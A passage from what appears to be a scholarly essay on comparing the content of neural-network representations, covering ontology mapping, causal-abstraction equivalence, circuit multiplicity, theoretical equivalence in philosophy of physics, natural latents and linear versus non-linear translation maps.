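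De Blanc's method for an agent that replaces its model of the world relies on the same idea, although it predates this work on networks. It matches states of the old and new models by what leads to them, what follows from them and what the agent would observe in them, regardless of their labels.

Each model has a list of possible states, a table T for every action and a table A for the sensors. T gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The method's two maps are φ, from new states to old ones, and φ⁻¹, in the other direction. Both can spread a state over several others, so φ⁻¹ need not exactly reverse φ. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, de Blanc wants

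T1 ≈ φ⁻¹ T0 φ and T0 ≈ φ T1 φ⁻¹ for every action, and

A1 ≈ A0 φ and A0 ≈ A1 φ⁻¹.

The first condition requires that if we translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict the result of an action there, and translate that result back, the answer is close to the new model's own prediction. A program measures the mismatches by KL divergence, adds them up, and gradually adjusts the maps to reduce the total. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states that φ assigns to it.

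In the corridor example, the agent can move left or right and can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal gives a value of 1 to the last of the four old positions and 0 to the others. The best map the program found for the five new positions was as follows.

| New position | Old position | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about a half each | 0 |
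| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The ends match up correctly, but the map is much less accurate in the middle. An agent that moves right from position 3 will certainly reach position 4, yet the prediction made through the old model gives position 4 a probability of only 36 per cent and position 5 a probability of 50 per cent. De Blanc remarks that translating there and back nearly recovers the original state. This is true at the ends, but position 3 returns to itself only 28 per cent of the time. If the goal had been to stand at old position 3, the agent would have given new position 3 a value of about a half, only because the corridor has an odd number of positions.

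The old goal could also have meant more than one thing, because the right-hand end of the old corridor was also the fourth position from the left. De Blanc grants that stopping one step short of the new end is a conceivable interpretation, though a less plausible one. The method selects the new end because the sensors give a distinctive reading there.

Sometimes nothing in the two models favours one map over another. For example, an agent might have a model of a ring of four rooms that look the same to its sensors, and a goal of being in room 1, because its programmers know that room 1 contains a charger. The agent then adopts a new model of the same ring with different labels. We can line up the two rings in four ways, all of which preserve every prediction, but only one maps the goal to the room with the charger. The program would return whichever map it reached from its random starting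 point, and the score would be perfect even if that map were wrong.

We could solve this by finding out which room the agent is in and which state each model uses to represent it. But that relies on the models' connection to the world, not just on how their states follow one another. Networks A and A* have the same problem, since every swap has the same result in both.

### Comparing algorithms without knowing them

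Testing for causal abstraction requires a candidate algorithm, and nobody has one for most of what large models do. Sun and Toneva try to determine whether two models use the same algorithm without working out what it is. They define an interpretation as an algorithm at a chosen level of detail, and an implementation as a model that the interpretation correctly describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

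Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples with a score called congruity. They start with two models and make variants of each by altering parts that don't matter for the task. Then they check whether the first model is closer to one of its own variants than to the second model. Here "closer" means that a linear map turns one model's activation vectors into the other's with less error. If p1 is how often the first model's own variant is closer, and p2 is the corresponding figure for the second model, then

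congruity = 1 − |p1 + p2 − 1|.

If both models have the same implementations, a model's own variants are no more likely to be closer than the other model's, so p1 and p2 are both a half and congruity is 1. If a model's own variants are always closer, p1 and p2 are both 1 and congruity is 0. However, the formula also wrongly gives 1 when p1 is 1 and p2 is 0, which could happen if the first model's variants were tightly clustered in the middle of a widely scattered set of the second model's variants.

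Sun and Toneva tested the score on models whose algorithms they knew. They devised six ways to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four begin by sorting the list. For example, one then checks that odd and even numbers alternate, and another checks that neighbours all differ by the same amount. The other two look for repeated numbers. One replaces each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list, then checks whether any two counts are the same.

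They turned each procedure into a transformer, the kind of network used for most language models, and trained 100 variants of it to respond to interventions as the original did. The variants had two to six layers and vectors of 32 to 2,048 entries. All 600 models were at least 96 per cent accurate, so their behaviour barely distinguished them. Congruity was high between variants of the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it reflected broad similarities between algorithms as well as exact matches.

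Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on a simple language task. Given a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Other researchers had already found one circuit for this task in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models, where a circuit is a part of a network that is enough to produce some behaviour. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by changing the activity of components outside the circuit. Average congruity was 0.13 between the two families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This suggests that researchers could learn how the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights does the task by studying the one with 160 million.

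This is less conclusive than the test with lists. Models in one family share an architecture and training data, which could make their vectors similar whether or not they use the same algorithm. Two of the Pythia models were also unexpectedly congruent with GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva can only suggest a reason.

### What the theorems guarantee

Sun and Toneva also prove results that relate the similarity of representations to the equivalence of interpretations. One of them puts an upper limit on the distance d between two interpretations:

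d ≤ κ1 + κ2 + r + 2ω + δ1 + δ2 + Δ.

The term d is the greatest distance from an implementation of either interpretation to the nearest implementation of the other. κ1 and κ2 are the greatest distances between two implementations of the same interpretation, and r is the dissimilarity of the two models' activation vectors. The other terms allow for error. ω covers the parts of the circuit that the vectors leave out, δ1 and δ2 measure how far each model's layers are from being linear transformations of its output, and Δ is the difference between the outputs.

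Even if the vectors match perfectly, this limit is at least κ1 + κ2. An algorithm described in broad terms can have very different implementations, which makes κ large and the guarantee weak.

Another theorem is meant to show that dissimilar vectors rule out equivalence. If two interpretations are within a distance ε of each other, then

ε ≥ (r − δ1 − δ2 − Δ) / (K + 1),

where K limits how much the vectors can change when the circuit changes. But a lemma in the appendix to the paper proves, under the same assumptions, that r is never greater than δ1 + δ2 + Δ. The right-hand side is therefore never above zero, and the theorem rules nothing out. The reason is that if every layer is nearly a linear transformation of the output, models with similar outputs must have similar layers. Network A shows how restrictive this is, since nobody can recover its two stored numbers from their sum.

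Under a theorem about congruity itself, a model's own variants will usually be closer to it than the other model is. This holds only if the two interpretations are further apart than implementations of the same interpretation are. The printed statement omits that condition, so it would apply even to two identical interpretations, where the chance that a variant is closer is actually a half. The experiments therefore support congruity better than the theorems do.

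The most important result for the role view is Sun and Toneva's: they show that if we may choose any level of detail, equivalence of interpretations reduces to sameness of behaviour, because any two models with the same outputs share the algorithm whose only step is to turn the input into the output. A role theorist therefore has to say how finely to divide the computation. In the congruity method, researchers make this choice implicitly when they decide which changes to a model count as harmless.

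### Many explanations of one small network

Even at a fixed level of detail, several algorithms may fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to do this with logic gates is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1, then output 1 if either check passes.

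The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search exhaustively. They removed parts of it in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed the function perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two algorithms and looked for groups of units that passed every interchange intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

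Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median for perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger model that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits.

This is a serious problem for the role view. If a unit checks for "at least one" under one explanation and for "only the first" under another, its role doesn't give it a single content. We also can't say that two networks have the same content whenever some algorithm fits both. One network might share an algorithm with a second, and the second might share a different algorithm with a third, even if the first and third share none.

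The totals overstate how much some of these explanations conflict. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a role theorist can accept that a network computes something twice. The 159 alignments involve only two algorithms. The 45,543 interpretations are of circuits that run on their own, and a unit's role in the whole network may depend on parts that the circuit leaves out. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter test, which would require an explanation to account for every part of the network or give a causal reason for ignoring it. That might eliminate many of the interpretations, but both algorithms still passed every swap.

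The task may also have been too simple to distinguish the explanations. Two inputs that are each 0 or 1 have only four combinations, so different gates often give the same results. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, though adding functions beyond four didn't reduce it significantly further. Models that do many things may therefore allow fewer explanations, but the number also rose sharply with network size. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out in these experiments, and it is hard to see why one extra unit should make an explanation false.

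Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network does have one true explanation, its own internal computation. Other explanations are faithful to the extent that they match the network's activity layer by layer. This restores uniqueness, but the only perfect match may then be the network itself. If so, halving B's unused number would matter again.

Another option is to stop requiring a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful for predicting and controlling a network even if others work equally well, and they compare this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics. But having a useful explanation of each of two networks isn't enough to determine whether they represent the same thing. Sun and Toneva's approach can distinguish two algorithms that both fit one network if they differ in which other networks they fit, but it doesn't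 determine which algorithm gives that network its content.

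## The view that content depends on what is represented in the world

Networks A and A* have the same weights, so they match by every criterion described so far. But A was trained on temperatures and A* on prices. If content depends on what a network represents in the world, the numbers in A represent temperatures and those in A* represent prices, and comparing the numbers alone could not reveal this difference.

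Weatherall gives a similar example from physics, Brownian motion, which is the random jittering of a pollen grain in a fluid. Financial economists use the same mathematics for share prices. We can turn one theory into the other by replacing "position" with "price" throughout, but the two are still theories of different things.

### Equivalence as sameness of interpretation

In 1982 the philosopher Lawrence Sklar made this point with two one-sentence theories, "All lions have stripes" and "All tigers have stripes". Teitel (2021), in *What Theoretical Equivalence Could Not Be*, notes that they pass the tests of definitional equivalence, Morita equivalence and Quine's intertranslatability, because swapping one word turns one theory into the other. Yet the first theory is false and the second is true, or nearly so.

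Sklar concluded that equivalence depends on what the terms of a theory mean. Coffey (2010), in *Methodology, Reformulation, and Underdetermination*, describes an interpretation as a mapping that specifies what a theory's mathematical objects and structures correspond to in the world. In later work he argues that two theories are equivalent if they have the same interpretation. This interpretational equivalence explains how Glymour and Weatherall could accept the same theorem about Newtonian gravity but disagree about whether its two forms are one theory.

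In *Scientific representation and theoretical equivalence*, Nguyen (2017) says that two models have the same representational content if they have the same target, meaning the thing in the world they model, and license the same claims about it. A model licenses claims through an interpretational schema, a rule that translates facts about the model into statements about the target. The schema can ignore some facts about the model, and it doesn't require the model to resemble the target. Nguyen draws an analogy with a perfect copy of the *Mona Lisa* shown in a class on forgery, which may represent something different from the original although the paint is in the same places.

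We can apply these conditions to networks, though Nguyen doesn't. Suppose that B, like A, learned from pairs of temperatures.

| Network | Stored for (2, 1) | Schema | Claim about the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | each number is a temperature | it is 2 degrees in one place and 1 degree in the other |
| B | (3, 1) | half the sum and half the difference of the two numbers are the temperatures | it is 2 degrees in one place and 1 degree in the other |
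| A* | (2, 1) | each number is a price | one item costs 2 dollars and the other costs 1 dollar |

A and B now have the same content despite storing different numbers, and A and A* have different content despite storing the same ones.

*Theoretical Equivalence and Duality* (2019) describes an intermediate case, in which two formalisms match and their subject matters have matching structures, but the subject matters themselves are different. A and A* are an example if temperatures and prices vary in the same way. Full equivalence, which the paper calls physical equivalence, requires the same subject matter. In a disputed example from string theory, a systematic translation connects a theory that describes a space of radius R with one that describes a space of radius 1/R. According to Weatherall, Dean Rickles takes such pairs to describe one underlying structure, while Jeremy Butterfield holds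 that R and 1/R are different radii, so the theories are incompatible.

### Who interprets a network

Sklar, Coffey and Nguyen were writing about theories that people use. Physicists can decide that an equation is about pollen. Since nobody makes that decision for the numbers in a hidden layer, something else has to determine what they are about. The obvious candidates are the data the network learned from and the things that affect its inputs now.

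Training and current inputs usually give a representation the same content, but suppose we connect A* to two thermometers without changing its weights. If content comes from training, A* still represents prices and is now wrong about nearly everything, but if it comes from current inputs, A* represents temperatures and is right. The view that content depends on the world therefore needs a theory of which connections determine content, and philosophers of mind have not agreed on one. In practice, the choice matters most when people use a network on inputs unlike those it learned from.

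### Whether formal tests show anything about content

Teitel goes further than the other critics and argues that formal criteria have little significance outside mathematics, because people can use any sentence or mathematical structure to mean almost anything. A community could use "all dogs have fleas" to mean that all philosophers have fleas, or could negate a sentence by writing it in a different font. We therefore can't ask whether two structures have the same content until we know how people are using them.

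Defenders of formal criteria reply that they also require equivalent theories to make the same predictions. This requirement handles the example of lions and tigers, because we can tell the animals apart by looking at them. But Teitel's next example meets it. In a world with a Newtonian state of absolute rest, one person claims that the centre of mass of the universe is moving at 1 metre per second, and another claims that it is moving at 2. The claims have the same form and no observation can distinguish them, but they can't both be true. Norton would probably call absolute speed superfluous structure, but that reply relies on a judgement about what is real, which the formal test doesn't supply.

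Hudetz, in *Definable categorical equivalence*, wants to supplement a formal criterion with conditions that preserve interpretation. According to Teitel, the formal test becomes redundant if the added condition comes close to requiring the same content. If the condition is much weaker, we need an argument that it is enough, and that argument, more than the formal test, will establish that the content is the same.

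Teitel mainly argues against a claim about general relativity. The textbook version of the theory starts from a collection of spacetime points. Another version, which uses Einstein algebras, drops the points and keeps only functions that were originally defined on them. Sarita Rosenstock, Thomas Barrett and Weatherall proved that the two versions match as categories. They suggested that the philosophical views associated with the two versions, that spacetime points exist and that they don't, are equivalent too.

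Teitel thinks this conclusion depends on the unstated assumption that two theories have the same content if they agree on everything relevant to physics. To show that the assumption is false, Teitel imagines physicists with two versions of particle physics, written in different fonts. One font means that all fundamental particles are conscious, and the other means that none are. Both versions are equally good for doing physics, but they clearly differ in content. A defender might answer that we already understood the word "conscious", whereas "spacetime point" gets its meaning from the mathematics. Teitel replies that Newton and Leibniz argued about points of space long before the mathematics of general relativity existed. Physics textbooks also have to explain in ordinary words what their symbols represent.

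This seems right as an argument that a formal match isn't sufficient for the same content, but it is less damaging to the view that a match is only necessary. *A Middle Way on Theoretical Equivalence* (2022) suggests that full equivalence in physics requires some kind of structural equivalence, among other things. Weatherall's defence of formal criteria is also modest. We would have no use for them if we could easily tell what theories claim about the world and compare those claims directly. Since we can't, formal criteria can help establish which interpretations are available, as they did with the potentials in electromagnetism.

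Teitel finds it mysterious that researchers would put so much effort into proving that theories match if a match is only a necessary condition. For networks, however, a necessary condition is useful because failing it can rule out an interpretation. Network D, for example, stores only the sum of two input temperatures. People could agree to use that sum as a symbol for anything, but it can't carry the information that the first temperature is higher than the second. A formal test therefore shows that D doesn't represent both temperatures, whatever D learned from.

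### Quine's indeterminacy of translation

Weatherall adds that interpretational equivalence may only postpone the problem, because we have to state an interpretation in some language and then need to know when two interpretations are the same. Dewar (2023), in *Interpretation and equivalence; or, equivalence and interpretation*, finds that philosophers of science often treat interpreting a theory like interpreting foreign literature. If so, a well-known argument about translation applies to them too.

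Quine imagined a linguist who visits people whose language nobody else knows. A rabbit runs past, and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is present, so are undetached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and "gavagai" could mean any of these. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at one also points at the others. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but this requires translating "same", and translating it differently can make the answer fit any of the three meanings. Quine concluded that several complete translations would fit everything the speakers do, and that there is no fact about which is correct.

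The indeterminacy of translation is a stronger claim than the underdetermination of theories by evidence, which Quine also defended. A theory can be true even if the evidence doesn't favour it over a rival, but if translation is indeterminate, there is no fact about which of two translations is correct when the evidence fits both. This threatens any view on which two representations have the same content because they stand for the same thing, since it denies that there is always a fact about what they stand for.

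### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from the problem, for which they cite Quine, that two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures. They observe that concepts nevertheless seem to carry over between minds. For example, babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the likely meanings before hearing it. They look for conditions that guarantee this kind of agreement.

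Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, observe the same things and assign the same probabilities to them. We can divide their observations into two parts, X1 and X2, such as two patches of a photograph. Each agent explains the observations with latent variables, which are quantities that its model posits but neither agent observes. Alice's latent variables may have nothing obvious in common with Bob's.

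Two properties of a latent variable matter here.

- It is a mediator if X1 and X2 are independent once we know its value, so that P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ), where Λ is the latent variable. The bias of a die mediates between two sets of rolls. A run of sixes in the first set makes sixes more likely in the second, but only because it is evidence about the bias.
- It is redundant if we can work out its value from X1 alone and also from X2 alone, so that Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a picture of it, as long as each patch shows some of the paint.

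A natural latent has both properties. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can estimate it from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about one chunk from the details of a distant one.

### Why a mediator determines what is redundant

Their central theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. Let M be the mediator and R the redundant variable. Given the value of M, X1 and X2 are independent, so anything we calculate from X1 is independent of anything we calculate from X2. But we can calculate R from either one, so R is independent of itself given M, which is possible only if M determines R.

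Let p be the probability, given M, that R has some value r. The two calculations are independent, so the probability that both give r is p × p. They always agree, so this probability is also p. Therefore p = p², which means that p is 0 or 1. Only one value of R is possible for each value of M.

This leads to a theorem about translation. Suppose Alice's and Bob's latent variables both mediate between X1 and X2. Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

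If Alice's variable is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's variable, which is a mediator, determines it. For the converse, assume Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses. Bob could use X1 itself, which mediates trivially because no uncertainty about X1 remains once we know it. Alice's variable must then be a function of X1. Bob could also use X2, so her variable must be a function of X2 as well. It is therefore redundant, and since it also mediates, it is natural.

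If both variables are natural, each is a function of the other, and they carry the same information under different labels.

### A coin with an unknown bias

Real cases are only approximate, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version with errors. They measure uncertainty in bits, where the result of a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty about R, once we know M, is at most

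e(M) + 2e(R).

Here e(M) measures how far X1 and X2 are from being independent given M, and e(R) is the greatest uncertainty about R that remains when we know only one of the two parts.

In their example, Carol has a coin and thinks its bias, the probability of heads, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She tosses it 1,000 times and finds the median of the results, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 tosses. X1 and X2 are the two batches, M is the bias, and R is the majority result in the first batch.

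The bias mediates perfectly, so e(M) is 0. The majority result is only approximately redundant, because we can read it exactly from the first batch but have to guess it from the second, which usually has the same majority. The average uncertainty in that guess is 0.058 bits, which is about what we should expect. Carol can estimate the bias from the second batch to within about 0.03 either way, so she is in real doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of a half. That has a probability of about 0.06, and in those cases her uncertainty is roughly 1 bit.

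According to the theorem, the bias determines the majority result to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Calculating the uncertainty directly gives about 0.04 bits, so the limit is correct but loose.

The example illustrates the theorem about mediators, but the majority result isn't a natural latent. Even when we know that heads was in the majority, the two batches remain strongly correlated, since 900 heads in the first makes about 900 likely in the second. The bias nearly determines the majority result, but this correlation shows that the reverse isn't true.

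### Agreement on what the agents observe

The theorem about translation assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the same observations. Trained networks are unlikely to agree exactly, but this requirement can probably be loosened. A lemma in the paper's appendix implies that if Bob's predictions differ from Alice's by a small KL divergence, the guarantee weakens by at most that amount. Nielsen and colleagues proved that models with a small KL divergence can have very different activation vectors. Their result is compatible with the lemma because they asked whether a linear map connects the vectors, while the theorem about mediators allows functions of any kind.

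The theorem also applies to single networks. Suppose a network reads the first half of a text, X1, and predicts the second half, X2, as well as anyone could from the first. All the information it uses has to pass through each layer, so each layer's activity mediates between the two halves. Each layer must therefore determine everything that both halves reveal on their own, such as the text's language or subject. Wentworth and Lorell similarly suggest, though less formally, that systems with limited capacity for passing on information will tend to represent natural latents. Neither argument shows that the information would be easy to read from a layer's activity.

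The requirement that Alice and Bob observe the same things matters more. The theorem doesn't apply to A and A*, because one observes temperatures and the other prices. But if temperatures and prices happened to have the same probabilities, the equations would be the same as for two agents looking at the same thermometers. Wentworth and Lorell therefore assume that we know what the observations are about, and show when this knowledge extends to the latent variables.

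For the same reason, the theorem doesn't refute Quine. Suppose one agent's latent variable is the presence of a rabbit and another's is the presence of undetached rabbit parts. Each is a function of the other, so they count as the same variable under the theorem, which therefore can't be used to determine which of the two "gavagai" means. The theorem does rule out a worse possibility, that nothing in the other agent's explanation of the same observations determines the first agent's variable, but only if that variable is a natural latent. This possibility matters more for most practical purposes, since an agent that protects rabbits will also protect their undetached parts.

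### Agreement on how to divide the observations

Alice and Bob must also divide their observations into the same parts, because different divisions can give different natural latents. Suppose they both see the same four readings from accurate thermometers, two in a kitchen and two in a cellar, and the temperatures of the two rooms are unrelated. Alice takes one thermometer from each room as X1 and the other two as X2. Each part gives both temperatures, so the natural latent is the pair of temperatures. Bob takes the kitchen thermometers as X1 and the cellar thermometers as X2. His two parts are unrelated, so his only natural latent is a constant, which carries no information.

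The diamond-making agent shows that the theorem can carry a concept over to a new physics, but that the choice of observations determines which concept. Suppose that a stone's hardness and the way it bends light each reveal whether it is a diamond, and are otherwise unrelated. Whether the stone is a diamond is then a natural latent between them. Any later physics that makes the same predictions and fully explains why the two properties go together must contain something that determines whether the stone is a diamond, even if that physics has no objects of type 6. An agent's programmers would like to have this kind of guarantee. But if carbon-14 diamonds are just as hard and bend light in the same way, this latent does not distinguish them from other diamonds. If the observations included the stone's density, we could choose parts that separate the two kinds.

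### Whether a natural latent exists

Often there is no natural latent. An exact one must be a quantity that we can calculate with certainty from either part and that explains all of the dependence between them. Two single tosses of Carol's coin have no such quantity. The probability of two heads is 1/3, as is the probability of two tails, and each mixed result has a probability of 1/6. Since all four results are possible, only a constant is certain to have the same value whichever toss we calculate it from, and a constant doesn't explain why the tosses tend to match. One agent could therefore use the first toss as its latent variable and another could use the second, and neither variable would determine the other.

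Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the bias of a die is an approximate natural latent between two batches of 500 rolls, but they don't calculate the error. No finite number of rolls determines the exact bias, so we have to round it. With coarse rounding, the two batches nearly always agree on the rounded value, but it leaves some of their correlation unexplained, while fine rounding explains the correlation but makes the batches often disagree about the value. In a rough calculation for Carol's coin with evenly spaced steps, both errors are about half a bit at best, and longer batches don't reduce this. Longer batches do let us use finer steps, so the rounded bias carries more information and the errors are smaller relative to it.

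One could avoid rounding by using a looser kind of natural latent, for which each part must give as much information about the latent as both parts together, but need not determine its value. Wentworth and Lorell used this "stochastic" kind in an earlier paper and found its guarantees less satisfying. The online version of *Natural Latents* announces a proof that wherever an approximate latent of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind does too, but an update reports a fatal flaw in the proof, so the problem is still open.

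### Whether the observer chooses the concepts

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that where natural latents exist, many kinds of mind will come to use them. Critics argue that what counts as natural depends on the observer, even for a gas. Physicists define a gas's entropy by counting the microscopic arrangements that look the same at a larger scale. Because positions and velocities vary continuously, there are infinitely many arrangements, so physicists have to divide them into cells before they can count. The laws of classical mechanics don't determine the size of the cells or which large-scale properties to track. Choosing these is called coarse-graining, and someone with different instruments or interests might choose differently.

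The argument about cell size is weaker than it looks, because making the cells smaller adds the same amount to the entropy at every energy. Temperature depends on how entropy changes with energy, so it stays the same. The choice of large-scale properties is harder to dismiss, because it resembles the choice of how to divide observations into parts, which Alice and Bob need to agree on before the theorem applies.

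A defender can answer that the gas itself limits the choice. *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations*, an essay by one of the paper's authors, points out that if our measurements of a gas are even slightly imprecise, its chaotic motion soon makes everything but a few summary statistics, such as temperature and pressure, useless for prediction. This is true whoever does the measuring. Many different divisions of the gas also lead to the same temperature, provided the chunks are large enough and far enough apart. So temperature is a good candidate for a concept that very different observers would share. It doesn't follow that concepts such as fairness, or even chairs, are equally robust.

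Changes of theory are harder for the defender. Wentworth and Lorell want to explain how concepts carry over from Newtonian gravity to general relativity. But when physicists rigorously derive Newtonian gravity as a limit of general relativity, they get its geometrised form, which has no gravitational force. Whether Newton's concept of force has carried over depends on whether this form is equivalent to Newton's original, and Glymour and Weatherall disagree about that. The theorem doesn't settle the question, because its guarantee covers only natural latents, and nobody has shown that gravitational force is one.

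Critics have another explanation for the similarities between trained networks that Huh and colleagues reported in support of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The networks might have developed similar representations because the same human interests and perception shaped their training data. People took the photographs, with cameras designed for human eyes, and wrote the text about things that interest people. A network trained only on protein folding or the distribution of galaxies might develop concepts that match nothing in ordinary language.

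According to the essay, shared concepts could have three separate sources: the guarantees about translation, the structure of the environment, and the structure of minds. The third would be a source if most ways of performing a task well use the same internal variables. If all three led to the same concepts, that would be strong evidence that the concepts don't depend on one group's data. So far this is a research programme, and the essay says that the assumption behind its example of the third source may be false.

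The theorems are compatible with the critics' explanation, since they apply only to agents who share their observations. A model trained on human text and photographs may develop concepts close to ours because of the shared data alone. An agent that collected its own data with instruments people don't have would share fewer observations with us, so the theorems would guarantee less.

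## How much freedom a translation between networks may have

Two networks can share all their observations and still store different numbers, so comparing them requires deciding which differences are only notation. On the translation view, two representations have the same content if a suitable map leads from each to the other, but the view doesn't specify which maps are suitable. The similarity and role views depend on the same choice. For example, a comparison of distances ignores rotations, and testing whether a network runs an algorithm requires a map from its activations to the algorithm's variables.

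### From reordering to any invertible function

The table lists four classes of maps, from strictest to loosest. Each class includes the ones above it.

| Maps allowed | What they preserve | What they treat as notation | Which of A, B and C match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorderings of the units | the value of every unit | the order of the units | none |
| Rotations, with reflections and a uniform change of scale | angles and relative distances | the directions of the axes and the overall size | A and B |
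| Invertible linear maps | what a linear probe can read | angles and distances | A, B and C |
| Invertible functions | which inputs have the same vector | everything else | A, B and C |

If we may only reorder units, no two of the three networks match, because only A has a unit for x1 and only B has one for x1 − x2. The map from A to B rotates, reflects and uniformly scales A's vectors, so A and B match in the second class, which allows these changes. C matches them only if we allow all invertible linear maps, which can also shear vectors and stretch them unevenly. If a linear probe can read a property from one network, another linear probe can read it from each of the others.

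Suppose network E stores (x1 + x2, x1³) and outputs the first number. We can recover x1 by taking the cube root of the second number, and then x2 by subtracting x1 from the first. An invertible function therefore connects E to each of the other networks, but no linear map does, so E matches them only under the loosest class. Two layers can match under this class even if one holds more numbers than the other. For example, if the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 9, a layer could store (2, 1) as the single number 21.

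In every class, A*, which learned from prices, matches A, but network D, which stores only the sum, does not.

### Why researchers usually choose linear maps

Most interpretability research allows only linear maps. The main argument for this restriction is that the next layer can undo any invertible linear map with new weights, without extra units or layers, because it starts by taking weighted sums of the activations. To use x1 in network E, by contrast, the rest of the network would have to compute a cube root, which takes non-linear units. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a similar reason for the popularity of linear maps in neuroscience: information that a linear map can extract is probably easy for other parts of the system to read.

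The argument applies to the layer that reads the activations, but not to the one that produces them. Suppose the hidden units are ReLUs, which never output a negative number. A would work as before for positive inputs, but B couldn't store the −1 for the input (1, 2), so it would store (3, 0), the same vector it would store for (0.5, 2.5). A rotation can therefore change what a layer of ReLUs can store, so there is a case for allowing little more than reorderings for such layers.

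Linear maps also don't account for signal strength. If B stored x1 − x2 scaled down to a millionth of its size, a linear map could still recover A's vectors, although even very slight noise would prevent the rest of the network from detecting the difference.

In other cases, allowing only linear maps may be too strict, because several later layers together can read information that no single layer could. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's order of magnitude to store the symbol's position in the sequence. According to the paper, no pretrained large language model is known to store a variable of its computation non-linearly, though some features take up several directions.

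Even linear maps can produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates two groups of inputs, another direction pushes the output one way or the other, and the groups are compact enough for the gaps involved. The two directions can be unrelated. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

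Sutter and colleagues' most realistic example is two-digit addition in Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights. The proposed algorithm has a variable for carrying a one, which is on for 27 + 64 and off for 18 + 11. If we copy its value from the second sum into the first, the answer should fall from 91 to 81. Using rotations alone, they found no such variable in the model. When they also allowed an arbitrary invertible linear map on two of the rotated coordinates, the copying worked. But deleting those two directions reduced the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so the model hardly used them for addition, unless other parts of it compensated for the deletion.

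### Wetzel's definition of the same information

Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, uses a much looser standard. Wetzel's aim is to find a readable formula for the quantity on which a classifier bases its decisions. The network may compute a complicated transformation of that quantity, so the definition ignores the transformation. Two functions f and g carry the same information if

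f(x) = φ(g(x))

for some invertible function φ. The radius and the area of a circle carry the same information in this sense, because we can calculate either from the other.

Searching for φ directly would be slow, so Wetzel compares gradients. The gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction in which f rises fastest at x. If f(x) = φ(g(x)), then ∇f(x) = φ′(g(x)) ∇g(x), where φ′ is the slope of φ, so both gradients lie along the same line. For x1 + x2 and its exponential, both gradients point along (1, 1) at every input. The gradient of x1² + x2² at (2, 1) is (4, 2), which is not parallel to (1, 1), so this function carries different information.

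Wetzel also offers a proof of the converse, that gradients with the same direction everywhere guarantee a suitable φ, but this isn't quite right. Let g(x) be x² for x between −1 and 1, and let f(x) be x² for x ≥ 0 and 2x² for x < 0. The two functions rise in the same direction at every point. But g is 0.25 at both 0.5 and −0.5, while f is 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.5 at −0.5, so no φ can calculate f from g.

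Wetzel applies the definition only to functions whose output is a single number, where it rules out a great deal. For example, the second number in B, x1 − x2, carries different information from either number in A. If we extended the definition to whole layers, it would rule out almost nothing, as is true of any translation that puts no limits on the maps.

### Stitching two networks together

We could test whether one network can use another's activations, instead of choosing a class of maps by argument. Model stitching is such a test. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014) to find out whether different representations of images capture the same information. To stitch two trained networks, we cut both at some layer and join the first part of one network, the sender, to the last part of the other, the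 receiver. We insert a small new layer, the stitch, between the two parts and train only that layer. If the combination is at least as accurate as the receiver was by itself, the two networks are compatible at that layer.

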